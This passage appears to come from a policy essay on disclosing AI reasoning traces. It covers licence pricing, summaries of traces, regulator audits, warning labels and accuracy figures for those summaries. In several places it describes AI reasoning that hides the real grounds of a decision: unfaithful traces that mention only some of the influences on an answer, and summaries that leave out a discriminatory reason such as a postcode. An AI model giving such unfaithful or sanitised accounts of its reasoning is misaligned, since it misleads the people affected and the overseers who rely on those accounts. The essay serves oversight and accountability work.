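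The business licences could discourage the customers who most need traces. Under the proposal, licences cost more for high-impact uses, so a lender investigating unfair refusals might pay more than a company generating advertising slogans. The maximum fine for misuse, 200% of the licence fee, might not deter a rival. On a €10,000 licence, the maximum would be €20,000, which could be far less than the traces are worth for training a competing model.

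A more basic fault in the plan for the public is that it could hide the model's reasons. Chen and colleagues argue that showing the reasoning could expose a hiring tool that favours certain groups, yet they also want software to remove repetition from the public version and flag "ambiguous or biased logic for revision". If a loan trace said "Bad postcode, decline", the revised version might omit the words the applicant needed. Their sample account includes "Cross-referenced authoritative sources Y and Z", which would suit almost any answer. They plan regular audits of the public text for clarity and safety, but a clear account that misstated the model's reasons could pass them.

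Asimov's Addendum calls for regulators overseeing high-risk systems to have decision processes they can audit. This fits the Court's approach to trade secrets, in which an authority sees the confidential material and decides what to pass on. The objection is that this would be expensive, because an authority would need staff who could test models as well as read traces. If officials only read the traces, a plausible argument could mislead them as easily as anyone else.

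Labelling is easier and reveals no secrets. The panel could carry the label "Another AI wrote this summary of the model's notes. It may leave out what decided the answer." The word "summary" alone would be less helpful, because readers might assume that the original notes are a complete record. Even a good label may have little effect. People in Chen, Gao and Liang's hiring experiment knew that the AI lacked a key fact, but its reasoning still swayed them. Readers also can't learn from a label what a particular summary leaves out.

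Companies could also publish accuracy figures for their summaries. An auditor would compare a random sample of summaries with the traces and count omissions, invented details and changes of meaning. If 30 of 1,000 summaries contained a serious error, the error rate would be 3%, plus or minus about one percentage point. The company would have to date the figure and repeat the audit whenever it changed the summarising model. Users would need to consent to the audit or have their details removed, since traces can contain what they told the chatbot.

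A company's summaries might be 97% accurate overall and still omit nearly every mention of an operator's instructions, so the auditor should report the most important errors separately. Judges may also disagree about what counts as an omission, as they did in Young's hint experiments, so the auditor would need to publish the criteria and some examples.

The figure would still not measure whether the trace is faithful. Suppose that traces mention 40% of the influences on a model's answers and that summaries keep 95% of those mentions. Readers of the summaries would learn of only 38% of the influences (0.40 × 0.95). A company that advertised only the 95% would mislead readers even though the figure is true, so it should publish the 40% next to it.
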